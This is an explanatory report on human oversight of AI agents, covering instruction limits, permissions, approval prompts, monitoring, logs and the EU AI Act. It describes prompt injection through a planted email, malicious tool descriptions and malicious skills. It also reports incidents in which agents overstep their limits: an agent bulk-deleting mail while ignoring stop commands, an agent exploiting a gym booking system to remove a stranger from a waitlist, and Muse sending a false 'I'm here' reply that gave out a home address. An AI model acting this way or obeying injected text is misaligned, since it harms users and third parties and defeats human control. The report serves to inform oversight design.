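# Human oversight of AI agents: can users limit instructions, manage permissions, monitor activity and keep logs?

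## AI agents, their users and the four safeguards

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal set by a person. A chatbot can draft an email, but an agent can also send it, delete files, run commands and spend money. Under official guidance, users should limit an agent's instructions, restrict its permissions, monitor what it does and keep logs. These four safeguards apply at different times and require different kinds of work from the user. By late 2026, that user often has no training in software.

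There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, instead describes features that agents commonly have: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that the user defines. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Tools matter most for oversight because a model without them can mislead users but cannot act on their accounts.

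### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as searching the mailbox, archiving a message or requesting a car. When the model writes a tool call, which is a request to use one of these tools, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text.

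In a hypothetical case, a woman with a flight on Friday tells her agent to tidy her inbox and book her a ride to the airport. The model first writes a plan, perhaps to sort the mail, find the flight details and then book a car. Its first tool call requests recent messages from her email service, which returns two hundred, including an airline's confirmation of a 9:40 departure. The model uses that time to choose its next calls, first to a map service for the length of the drive and then to a ride company for cars at 6:45. It may take her home address from its memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations. Between these calls it archives newsletters. This loop of call, result and next step continues until the model treats the job as finished or pauses for her input, unless she stops it first.

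Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, each prompt led to around ten actions on average and sometimes to more than a hundred. Users made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Programming is very different from tidying an inbox, but the example shows the same split, since the traveller chose the goal and the agent chose which messages counted as clutter.

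*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, sorts tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. An agent would use a perception tool to search the traveller's mailbox and action tools to archive, send and pay. Stein tracked 177,436 publicly available tools and estimated from downloads that action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of that growth came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a whole browser or computer. A ride company's tool can only deal with rides, while a browser tool lets the agent do nearly anything the traveller could do on any website where she has logged in.

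It also means that an agent may be able to reach the same data in several ways. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with her login details, or code that carries an access token. If she switches off the Drive tool but leaves the browser logged in, ChatGPT can still reach her Drive.

IMDA distinguishes this range of possible actions, the agent's action space, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to proceed. An agent that can only archive mail, but decides alone which mail to archive, has a small action space and a lot of autonomy. An agent that can access the traveller's bank account, but waits for her approval before each transfer, has a large action space and little autonomy.

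### Overreach and prompt injection

"Tidy" is vague. The traveller probably meant that the newsletters should go, but an agent could also take it as a reason to delete three years of old mail, or to tell a colleague that she will miss Friday's meeting. Neither action belongs to the task, though she may well have granted the access they need. Overreach is an action that goes beyond the task the user gave, whether or not the agent had permission to take it. Stein cites such errors by agents in live use, which deleted working databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

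The limits of a task are harder to identify when the user has not set them. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents inside ChatGPT that take on continuing responsibilities. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026), they also "find ways to help before you ask." If a Dot notices a clash in the traveller's calendar and moves an appointment, she may consider that helpful or an overreach, depending on whose appointment it was.

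Prompt injection is text from an outside source, such as a web page, email or file, that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. Suppose one of the two hundred messages contains an instruction for any assistant that handles the mailbox to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. The model receives that line as text, just as it received the traveller's request, and may act on it. According to Stein, how much harm this can do depends on the agent's access to the open web and the tools it has. An agent that browses the open web is more likely to encounter such text, and it can follow the instruction only if it has the necessary tool. If the traveller's agent could read mail but not send anything, it could not forward the statement.

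### Where the four safeguards act

Before the task starts, the traveller can tell the agent to archive but not delete, reply to nobody, and spend no more than $60 on the car. These restrictions, stated in ordinary language, are instruction limits. Each takes only a sentence to write, and they can cover wishes that no settings page has a switch for, such as leaving everything from her sister alone. But they reach the model as text, and nothing else enforces them. If the model misreads the instruction about deleting, or loses track of it two hundred messages later, nothing stops it from deleting messages.

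A permission, by contrast, works outside the model. When the traveller connected her email account, she granted certain kinds of access, and ordinary software checks each tool call against that grant. If the grant covers only reading and archiving, a call to delete fails, regardless of what the model has concluded. But a grant that allows archiving usually allows it for every message, so a traveller who wants newsletters archived and contracts left in place has to rely on instructions to the agent.

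Some products also put a person at this point. A permission prompt is a message that stops the agent until the user allows or denies one action. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service for its agents in which every purchase needs the user's approval and a security check, and the agent never sees the card details. A user who does not want to answer the same prompt repeatedly can often set a standing rule to allow, ask about or never permit a whole class of actions. The traveller might always allow archiving and always require a prompt before payment.

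Developers can also contain an agent by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions cannot affect anything outside. This suits programming, where an agent can work on a copy of the code. It is much less useful to the traveller, who wants the agent to make changes in her real inbox and get a real car to her door.

While the agent runs, she can watch it, and if she sees it deleting emails she can stop it with most of the mailbox still intact. That requires her to be there, and some consumer agents are meant to work without her. Dots keep working after the user closes the app (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). The user gives a Dot a goal and sets boundaries for what it can do alone, and it contacts her when it needs attention or more detail (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). Much of the monitoring then depends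 on the agent's judgement of when to interrupt her. Another arrangement is automatic review, in which a second model or program, instead of the user, allows or blocks each action.

How much attention she must give the task is therefore partly a design choice. IMDA sets out four levels of human involvement. At the first, she reviews and approves every action. At the second, she approves significant steps and can take over at any time. At the third, the agent involves her only for critical steps or failures. At the fourth, she observes, and someone may audit the agent's actions later. The agent could handle the inbox and the airport ride at any of these levels, though the ride probably needs closer oversight than the newsletters.

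After an agent has acted, the user can check the log, a stored record of what the agent did, when, with which access and on whose instruction. With a good log, the traveller can find the 140 messages that the agent archived and restore the six she wanted. The log would also show that the agent had forwarded her bank statement, but she could not take the statement back. A log can therefore help undo an action only if the action is reversible. Otherwise, it can still help establish what happened and who was responsible.

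### Who uses agents

Meta released Muse, a personal agent that browses the web, sends email and books travel, on 8 September 2026. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, according to a report on the company's earnings call (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them used it every day. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was above $200. People also commonly connected Muse to their email and calendars, according to a Ukrainian report on the same call (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*). Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took this as evidence that users trust the product's security. It is evidence that they are willing to connect their accounts, but the figures don't measure how many of them checked what access they were granting.

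OpenAI also reached the general public, but it started with high-end subscribers, mostly developers. It launched Dots for them on 29 September and opened the service on 2 December to subscribers who pay $20 a month, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. The cheapest personal plan with access had previously cost $100. OpenAI now advertises Dots for household tasks, such as spotting a rise in the internet bill, hunting for an apartment, and starting a refund request for a television once the user approves.

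People in other occupations are also adopting the professional tools. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026. About 20% of them were knowledge workers rather than developers, and that group was growing more than three times as fast, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By late August the head of Codex put its active users at 20 million, according to the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). That total may be too high for Codex alone, since the same article cites internal OpenAI data with a similar weekly figure for the company's coding and work agents combined.

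Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions covered about 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026, and a classifier could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions. Software and mathematical jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance. Among the rest, management, sales and legal occupations grew fastest. People outside software did nearly as well as those in it, with 26% of their sessions ending in success that could be verified from the transcript, compared with 30% for software workers.

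The study measured whether people got the work they wanted, so its result should not be taken as reassurance about oversight. It also rated people's expertise by their command of the task in hand. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert on that scale. For oversight, she is still a non-expert user, a person who uses an agent without a professional background in software or security. Her knowledge of accounts will not help her judge what she would expose by granting a request for access to her whole home folder.

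Most of the data on agents in use comes from programming. Software tools made up 67% of the tools in Stein's collection and 90% of the downloads. Anthropic's autonomy study sampled 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Sampling by tool call somewhat overstates programming's share, because a programming job can involve dozens of small file edits, while a restaurant booking takes a handful of calls. Both datasets end in early 2026, months before Muse and Dots existed.

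Much of what anyone can say about ordinary users is therefore inferred from programmers, and it isn't clear in which direction those inferences err. Programmers understand permissions and logs better than most people do, but the actions of a consumer agent are often easier to judge. It is much easier to see that a car is going to the wrong airport than to tell whether a long system command is safe.

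### Existence, use and effect

In Anthropic's sample, about 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude classified the calls from the text around them and had no information about safeguards elsewhere in a customer's system. Even if every label is right, the 80% figure measures only how often safeguards were present. It doesn't show whether the people with the power to approve actions were paying attention, or whether the safeguards prevented any harmful actions.

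Each safeguard raises three separate questions: whether it exists, whether people use it, and whether it works when they do. Inspecting the traveller's email service is enough to show whether it lets her withhold permission to delete. Finding out whether people in her position turn deletion off takes usage records or observation. To learn whether the setting prevents losses, someone has to test it against an agent that tries to delete, and check that the agent cannot get the same result through the browser.

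A safeguard can exist and be used without preventing mistakes. ChatGPT Wallet, for example, requires users to approve every purchase before it goes ahead. This ensures that they make a decision each time, but it does not show how good those decisions are. If the agent books a car for the wrong day and the traveller checks only the price before approving, she will miss her flight even though the safeguard worked as designed.

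## What official guidance and law ask of users

Official guidance on AI agents covers all four safeguards, but it is mainly addressed to organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026, for government, critical infrastructure and industry. IMDA wrote Singapore's framework (version 1.5, updated on 5 June 2026) for organisations that build agents or buy them from others. Both documents are advice, whereas the European Union's AI Act is law and carries fines. The Act's duties on logging and human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk and start in December 2027 at the earliest. They do not bind people who use an agent in their private lives.

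Most of these ideas predate the products. In December 2023, Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which divided responsibility among the model's developer, the system's deployer and the user. They proposed limiting the actions an agent can take, requiring approval for the most consequential ones, making its activity clear to the user and ensuring that someone can always interrupt it.

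| | Five Eyes agencies | Singapore (IMDA) | EU AI Act (high-risk systems only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruction limits** | Clear objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules, plus hard constraints | Set procedures for the agent to follow; system-level controls rather than prompts for risky actions | No specific duty in Articles 12, 14 or 26 |
| **Permissions** | Minimum access for the task; never broad or unrestricted access | Minimum tools and data, with access controls to enforce the limit | No specific duty in Articles 12, 14 or 26 |
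| **Approval** | A person approves high-impact actions in advance | Checkpoints for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Overseers must be able to override or stop the system; no general duty to approve each action |
| **Monitoring** | Continuous, including the agent's internal processes | Human oversight together with automated alerts | Deployers monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a risk |
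| **Logs** | Comprehensive, and out of the agent's reach | A record of actions, decisions and interactions | Systems record events automatically; deployers keep logs for at least six months |
| **Addressed to** | Developers, vendors and operators | Organisations that deploy agents | Providers and professional deployers |
| **Legal force** | Advice | Advice | Law, applying from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

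### Limits on instructions and access

The Five Eyes agencies recommend written restrictions for agents, combined with controls that an agent cannot override. In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent that installs software updates permission to change files anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious employee outside the IT department asks the agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow the deletion and nothing checks who is asking. A written instruction never to delete logs might have prevented this, but the company could have made sure by withholding permission to delete them.

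IMDA generally prefers limits built into software to instructions given to the agent. An organisation that does not want an agent to use a certain tool should block the tool, not just tell the agent not to use it. If steps must happen in a fixed order, developers should build that order into the software. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in a rule, such as harmful content, where a second model may work better than a fixed filter.

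IMDA recommends limiting an agent's action space by giving it only the tools and data its task requires, and deciding separately whether it may only read information or also change it. Organisations should also be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline. As a rule of thumb, a person should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. This restricts agents in a company, where a junior employee cannot open the payroll, but it does very little for the traveller at home, who has full authority over her own inbox and bank account and can give all of it to an agent.

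The Five Eyes agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, few employers could connect an agent to a mailbox that contains bank statements, although email is among the accounts Muse's users most often connect. The agencies are not entirely consistent, since the same document includes recommendations for approving high-stakes actions. They seem to expect that some organisations will give agents riskier work anyway.

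### Approval when attention is scarce

The agencies say a person should approve actions such as system resets, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. ChatGPT Wallet's rule that every purchase needs approval fits this advice. Relying solely on a Dot to contact its user when it judges that something needs attention would not be enough.

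IMDA recommends checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent behaves oddly, such as by choosing a delivery route twice as long as usual. Users may add their own, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount. The approval request should be short and make the risk clear. IMDA suggests letting the person edit a complicated plan before the agent starts, since a yes-or-no choice may not be enough.

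Yet IMDA concedes that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale." Agents act too quickly for people to catch every mistake in time, and constant requests tire the people who answer them. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well for a while. The Five Eyes agencies also warn that agents can outpace the people who monitor them. So under both documents, organisations have to choose where to focus human attention.

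Dayos, a company that automates office work, described to IMDA how it made that choice for its own IT requests. It scored each type of request by how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer. The employee who asked for help confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer later audits a selection of these requests. For another 30%, the agent finds the likely cause of a problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos gives no error rates for these tiers, so it's unclear how many mistakes the arrangement prevents.

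The traveller could sort her own tasks in the same way. Archiving a newsletter is easy to undo, so the agent could do it on its own, while bank transfers might stay off limits. But she would have to assess the risks, approve the actions and audit the results herself, whereas Dayos has different people for these jobs.

IMDA's idea of end-user responsibility also fits households badly here. It says organisations should tell users what an agent can do, what data it can reach and what their own responsibilities are. They should then train employees to supervise the agent and ensure that reviewers know enough about the subject of its work. Within a company, IMDA expects users to attend this training, follow company policy and report problems. A company can train a weak reviewer or appoint a better one, but at home the person who wants the task done is usually the only reviewer available.

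### Advice for people who run a personal agent

IMDA's advice on OpenClaw is more relevant to household users. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people direct through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), it started as a hobby project, and its developers released it in November 2025 with few security controls. Unless the user turns on a sandbox, OpenClaw can open any file the user's account can open, including the stored credentials it uses to reach other services. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, with over 100 rated high and more than 10 rated critical. The developers had fixed many, but researchers were still finding new ones.

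Another risk comes from add-ons called "skills", files of instructions and code for particular tasks, which OpenClaw users can download from public marketplaces with little vetting. By mid-February, security researchers had identified 824 malicious skills on one marketplace, ClawHub. Some were disguised as video downloaders or tools for Google's office software but contained a program that steals data from Apple computers.

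IMDA advises individuals not to use OpenClaw for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. It also recommends running the agent on a separate device or a rented cloud machine rather than on a main computer that holds such data. The agent should have its own accounts instead of the user's, and access only to the files it needs. Several agents with narrow jobs are safer than one that can do everything, because an attacker who takes over a calendar agent does not also get the files.

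Users should test these restrictions before relying on them. They can ask OpenClaw to open a file that should be out of its reach and check that it fails, or ask it to clean up a folder and see whether it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything. IMDA warns that an approval rule written only into the agent's instructions may be bypassed or "forgotten". It also advises against leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods and recommends moving its logs, because OpenClaw by default stores them in a temporary folder that the computer empties at every restart.

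Anyone can follow some of this advice, such as not connecting a bank account. Moving the logs requires changing a setting that people without technical training may not know exists. Other measures, such as sending all the agent's traffic through an intermediary that supplies passwords only when needed, require a professional. IMDA accepts that personal experiments carry different risks from corporate use, but it mostly doesn't say which measures an individual can reasonably skip.

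Following this advice as strictly as possible makes a personal agent much less useful. The traveller's agent needs access to her email to find her flight and a means of payment to book the car. IMDA acknowledges that users have to trade safety against helpfulness, and asks them to accept the risk deliberately, not because they overlooked a default setting.

China, like Singapore, has addressed OpenClaw's users. In March 2026 it released security guidance on OpenClaw for users, cloud providers and developers, according to a notice from its State Council Information Office that IMDA cites.

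### Oversight and logging duties in the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibilities between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers. Under Article 12, a provider must build a high-risk system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The records should help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.

Article 14, as reproduced by the law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when something goes wrong, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the controls can differ from one system to another.

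The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe the resulting division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. In practice, even a reviewer who knows about the bias can, after dozens of requests, approve the next one without reading it.

Much of Article 14 suits systems that recommend something to a person who then decides. If a system suggests rejecting a loan application, a bank employee can disregard the suggestion before the applicant hears of it. An agent may have already sent an email or completed a payment, so the power to reverse its output is of little use. Article 14 allows permissions and prompts that could stop such actions beforehand, but generally requires neither.

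According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must use a high-risk system in line with the provider's instructions for use. These instructions are a manual for the people running the system, not the restrictions a user gives an agent. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. An employer that appoints an overseer who has no power to stop the agent would not meet this requirement.

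Deployers must monitor the system while it is running. If they have reason to think that it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when they follow the manual, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

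Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs that are "under their control" for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Many agents run on a vendor's servers, so a company that cannot obtain the vendor's records may have very little to keep. Deployers are required only to store the logs, although they would probably need to read at least some of them to monitor the system properly.

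### High-risk agents and the delay

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, not on whether it is an agent. One high-risk group is stand-alone systems in sensitive fields, which include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The other is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

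An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore normally be high-risk, while one that tidies the recruiter's inbox would not. Even within the sensitive fields, there are exceptions for systems that the provider has assessed, and documented, as posing no significant risk of harm. A company that turns a general-purpose agent into a tool for ranking applicants can itself become the provider under Article 25, and then has to meet the provider's duties as well.

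These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the sensitive fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers said they did this because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. They left the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26 unchanged. As of December 2026, no deployer yet has a duty under Article 26 to appoint an overseer or keep an agent's logs.

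If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they use comply. The definition of a significant change will matter a great deal for agents, because vendors often replace the underlying model without renaming the product.

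A more general duty already applies to organisations that provide or deploy any AI system, whether or not it is high-risk. They previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Omnibus weakened this duty, and since July they have had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An accountancy firm that gives its staff an agent that is not high-risk therefore has some duty to help them understand it, but Article 26 does not require the firm to monitor the agent or keep its logs.

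### Personal use

Article 2(10) of the AI Act, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page, exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when their use is purely personal. The European Commission's *Recital 13* page likewise describes a deployer as any person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity."

The traveller is therefore outside Article 26 for two separate reasons. She is using the agent privately, and tidying an inbox is not a high-risk use. If she were a self-employed consultant and used the agent for client email, she would count as a deployer, but her agent still would not be high-risk. If her employer used it to rank job applicants, the employer would be the deployer and would have to choose a competent person to oversee it. Mixed use, such as booking a work trip through her private account, is harder to classify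 because the exemption covers only "purely personal" activity. For an ordinary booking agent this uncertainty matters little, since Article 26 would not apply either way.

It makes sense not to require households to appoint trained overseers or store logs for six months. But the exemption removes users' duties without giving them any protection in return. A provider of a high-risk system must still build in logging and human oversight, even if the system is used at home. Most household agents are not high-risk, so Articles 12 and 14 do not oblige the companies that sell them to provide a log or a stop button.

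Other EU laws still protect her, including those on consumer rights, product safety and personal data. But none of the AI Act's oversight articles gives her a right to a particular permission setting or approval prompt. The product she has chosen and its terms of service largely determine whether she can let an agent archive her mail without letting it delete anything.

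## Limits written as instructions

When the traveller tells her agent to confirm before acting, the program around the model adds her sentence to the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply or tool call. The context also holds the developer's instructions, tool descriptions, the earlier conversation and the results of previous calls. After two hundred emails, her sentence is a very small part of the context. Developers train models to follow such requests, so the model may well write her a question before it deletes anything. But if it writes a tool call instead, the program runs that call as if she had never asked for confirmation.

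While the model complies, the traveller may not notice that nothing enforces her limit. A question that the model chose to write can look much like a permission prompt, but the software holds the action back only when there is a permission prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) states that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

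### How instruction limits fail

"Confirm before acting" is ambiguous. It could mean one confirmation for the whole plan or a separate one for each of 140 newsletters. If the agent adds a step after the traveller approves the plan, it has to determine whether her approval covers that step. IMDA's list of agent risks includes both misreading what a user wants and drifting from an earlier plan. IMDA adds that safeguards written as prompts tend to vary between users, so two people who want the same protection may end up with different protection.

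A clear limit can still drop out of an agent's context. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest what it would archive or delete from her inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to." The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. On her real one, the agent started deleting messages in bulk, according to posts and screenshots that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. One command was meant to trash everything from before 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it to stop three times over the next three minutes, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

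Yue blamed compaction for losing her instruction. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a task grows too long, the program replaces older parts of the context with a summary. But she was not certain that this was the whole explanation. Before the incident she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and she thought she might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. In either case, the only limit on what the agent could do to her mail was text. Her messages telling it to stop were also text, and evidently nothing in the software made the agent halt when she sent them.

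In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reported that Yue called this a "rookie mistake". That seems a little harsh, since she had tested the limit before relying on it, as IMDA advises OpenClaw's users to do. Her test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. A non-expert user would have even less reason to suspect that mailbox size could affect whether an agent follows an instruction.

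Limits can also conflict with the goal. In the Australian gym case of August 2026, an extreme example, the user had not thought to set the relevant limit at all. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* reports that Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, was experimenting with OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude. The agent first found a way to book classes well beyond the gym's normal time limit. Later, when Andrew was fourth on a waitlist, he asked whether it could move him to the top. According to eSecurity Planet's *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member*, the agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the first person on the waitlist. That alone would have moved Andrew only to third place. He asked the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't.

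Andrew's question can be read as a request for information, but the agent responded by acting. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded to the case with a notice warning of "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a loophole that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended. ASD also lists ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the conditions that make unsafe actions more likely. It advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review and approve their actions, particularly when other people or outside services are involved.

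Better wording might have helped Andrew, but it is hard to see how he would have known what to write. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* asks whether he was supposed to request a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list". A friend booking the class for him would not need to be told this. People can write specific limits only for the harms they foresee. A broader limit, such as "ask me before you do anything that affects another person", would have covered this case if the model had classed the cancellation as such an action and prioritised the limit over the goal.

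Attackers exploit the same weakness deliberately through prompt injection. Developers train models to give more weight to the user's words than to an attacker's, but the model still has to tell them apart. The attacker's text could arrive in an email, but Yan warns that a malicious tool could also carry it in its description, which a model reads to find out what the tool does. No central authority checks that these descriptions are accurate.

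### Prompts, rules and structure

IMDA contrasts prompt-layer controls, which are instructions to the model, with "structural, rule-based" controls, which work through fixed logic in the surrounding system. It does not define structural and rule-based controls separately, but its examples suggest a distinction. A rule-based control checks an action the agent attempts and blocks it if it breaks a rule. A structural control denies the agent the means to attempt an action, or makes the action available only after certain other steps.

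Suppose the traveller wants to spend no more than $60 on her ride to the airport and uses a prompt-layer control, writing the limit in her request. The model will probably look for a cheaper car, but it might leave tolls out of the total or treat $64 as close enough because she has a flight to catch, and nothing would prevent the booking.

Her payment service has a rule-based control that rejects any charge above $60. The agent can no longer pay for the $64 car, however good its reasons for choosing it. But the service checks only the amount, so it will accept a $58 charge for a car on the wrong day. If the limit applies to each payment instead of the total, it will also accept charges for two cars at $40 each.

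A structural version of the limit would give the agent a tool that can find cars and prepare a booking but cannot pay. The traveller then completes the purchase herself in the ride company's app. The agent cannot spend anything, even if it fails to apply the limit or follows an injected instruction. This is less convenient, because she will have no car if she falls asleep before completing the booking.

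Companies can combine these controls. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, described to IMDA an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use and the most it can transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware and the agent receives only reference codes, so an attacker who took control of the agent could not make it reveal account numbers. Terminal 3's description includes no error rates.

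Another company, Stability Solutions, combines written limits with other safeguards. Its agent answers outsiders' questions about the company and has explicit instructions meant to keep it from disclosing trade secrets. Employees also vet the questions before the agent sees them, and the agent works from a specially selected set of data. The company expects to stop vetting questions as the agent becomes more reliable. The company would then depend more on the written limits, although the selected data would still restrict what the agent could disclose.

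### Permission and intent

Permissions enforced by software can work correctly and still let an agent go beyond its task. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace listing for his keyboard. Muse accepted a buyer's offer, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Robb learned of this only after the buyer had arrived outside his home late at night. Muse had replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, though he was out. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, which drew on The Guardian's reporting, reports that the buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. Robb later made amends with the buyer but could not undo the disclosure of his address.

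Muse did have controls outside the model. SiliconANGLE describes a component called the Sentinel, which handles every interaction with the outside world and which the agent cannot override. If an existing policy authorises an action, it goes ahead. Otherwise, the user gets a permission prompt. According to EconoTimes, Robb said that a standing setting for Marketplace messages had let Muse arrange the pickup, but that he had expected another request for approval before anyone visited.

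Meta said that Muse usually asks for permission (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). At the time, Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authorisation it already had (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). If Robb's explanation is right, the Sentinel may have worked as designed, because Robb had allowed Muse to reply to buyers and the message containing his address was a reply.

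Narrower permissions would reduce this problem but not remove it. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and applies the user's rules to each call. It classifies tools by what they can do in general and does not inspect the details of each call, so a rule about sending messages would treat a message asking about the price the same as one containing a home address. Meta could add a filter that blocks addresses, but the traveller's agent has to give her address to the ride company. Whether the agent should share the address depends on who is asking and why, which a simple list of allowed actions does not record.

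In the gym case, the booking software allowed Andrew's agent to make a cancellation that neither he nor the gym had agreed to. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the software checked whether customers could make reservations and join waitlists, but not whether the booking they cancelled was their own. Because Andrew could not add the missing check to the gym's system, he could only have restricted his own agent, for example by requiring approval for every cancellation.

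People consider intent when deciding whether to grant an agent's request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. One interviewee would probably allow a request that made sense for the job and decline one that seemed unrelated. These are professionals describing their own habits, and non-expert users may behave differently. This test is sensible, but people can apply it only if the agent asks them, and Robb says he was never asked about the pickup.

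Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. For the traveller, that might mean a permission tied to the airport booking that lets the agent send her address only to the ride company she had chosen.

### Refusing an action without refusing the aim

An agent may keep pursuing a result after the user refuses its request for permission. Suppose the traveller denies a request to delete old newsletters. The program returns the denial to the model as the result of that one call, but her original request to tidy the inbox stays in the context. The agent might then try to move the newsletters to the trash through the browser, or set up a filter that removes them automatically. She may have meant that it should never delete anything, but the denial alone could equally mean that she objected to deleting those particular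 messages or to that way of removing them. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest that systems let users indicate whether they are rejecting one action or an entire approach.

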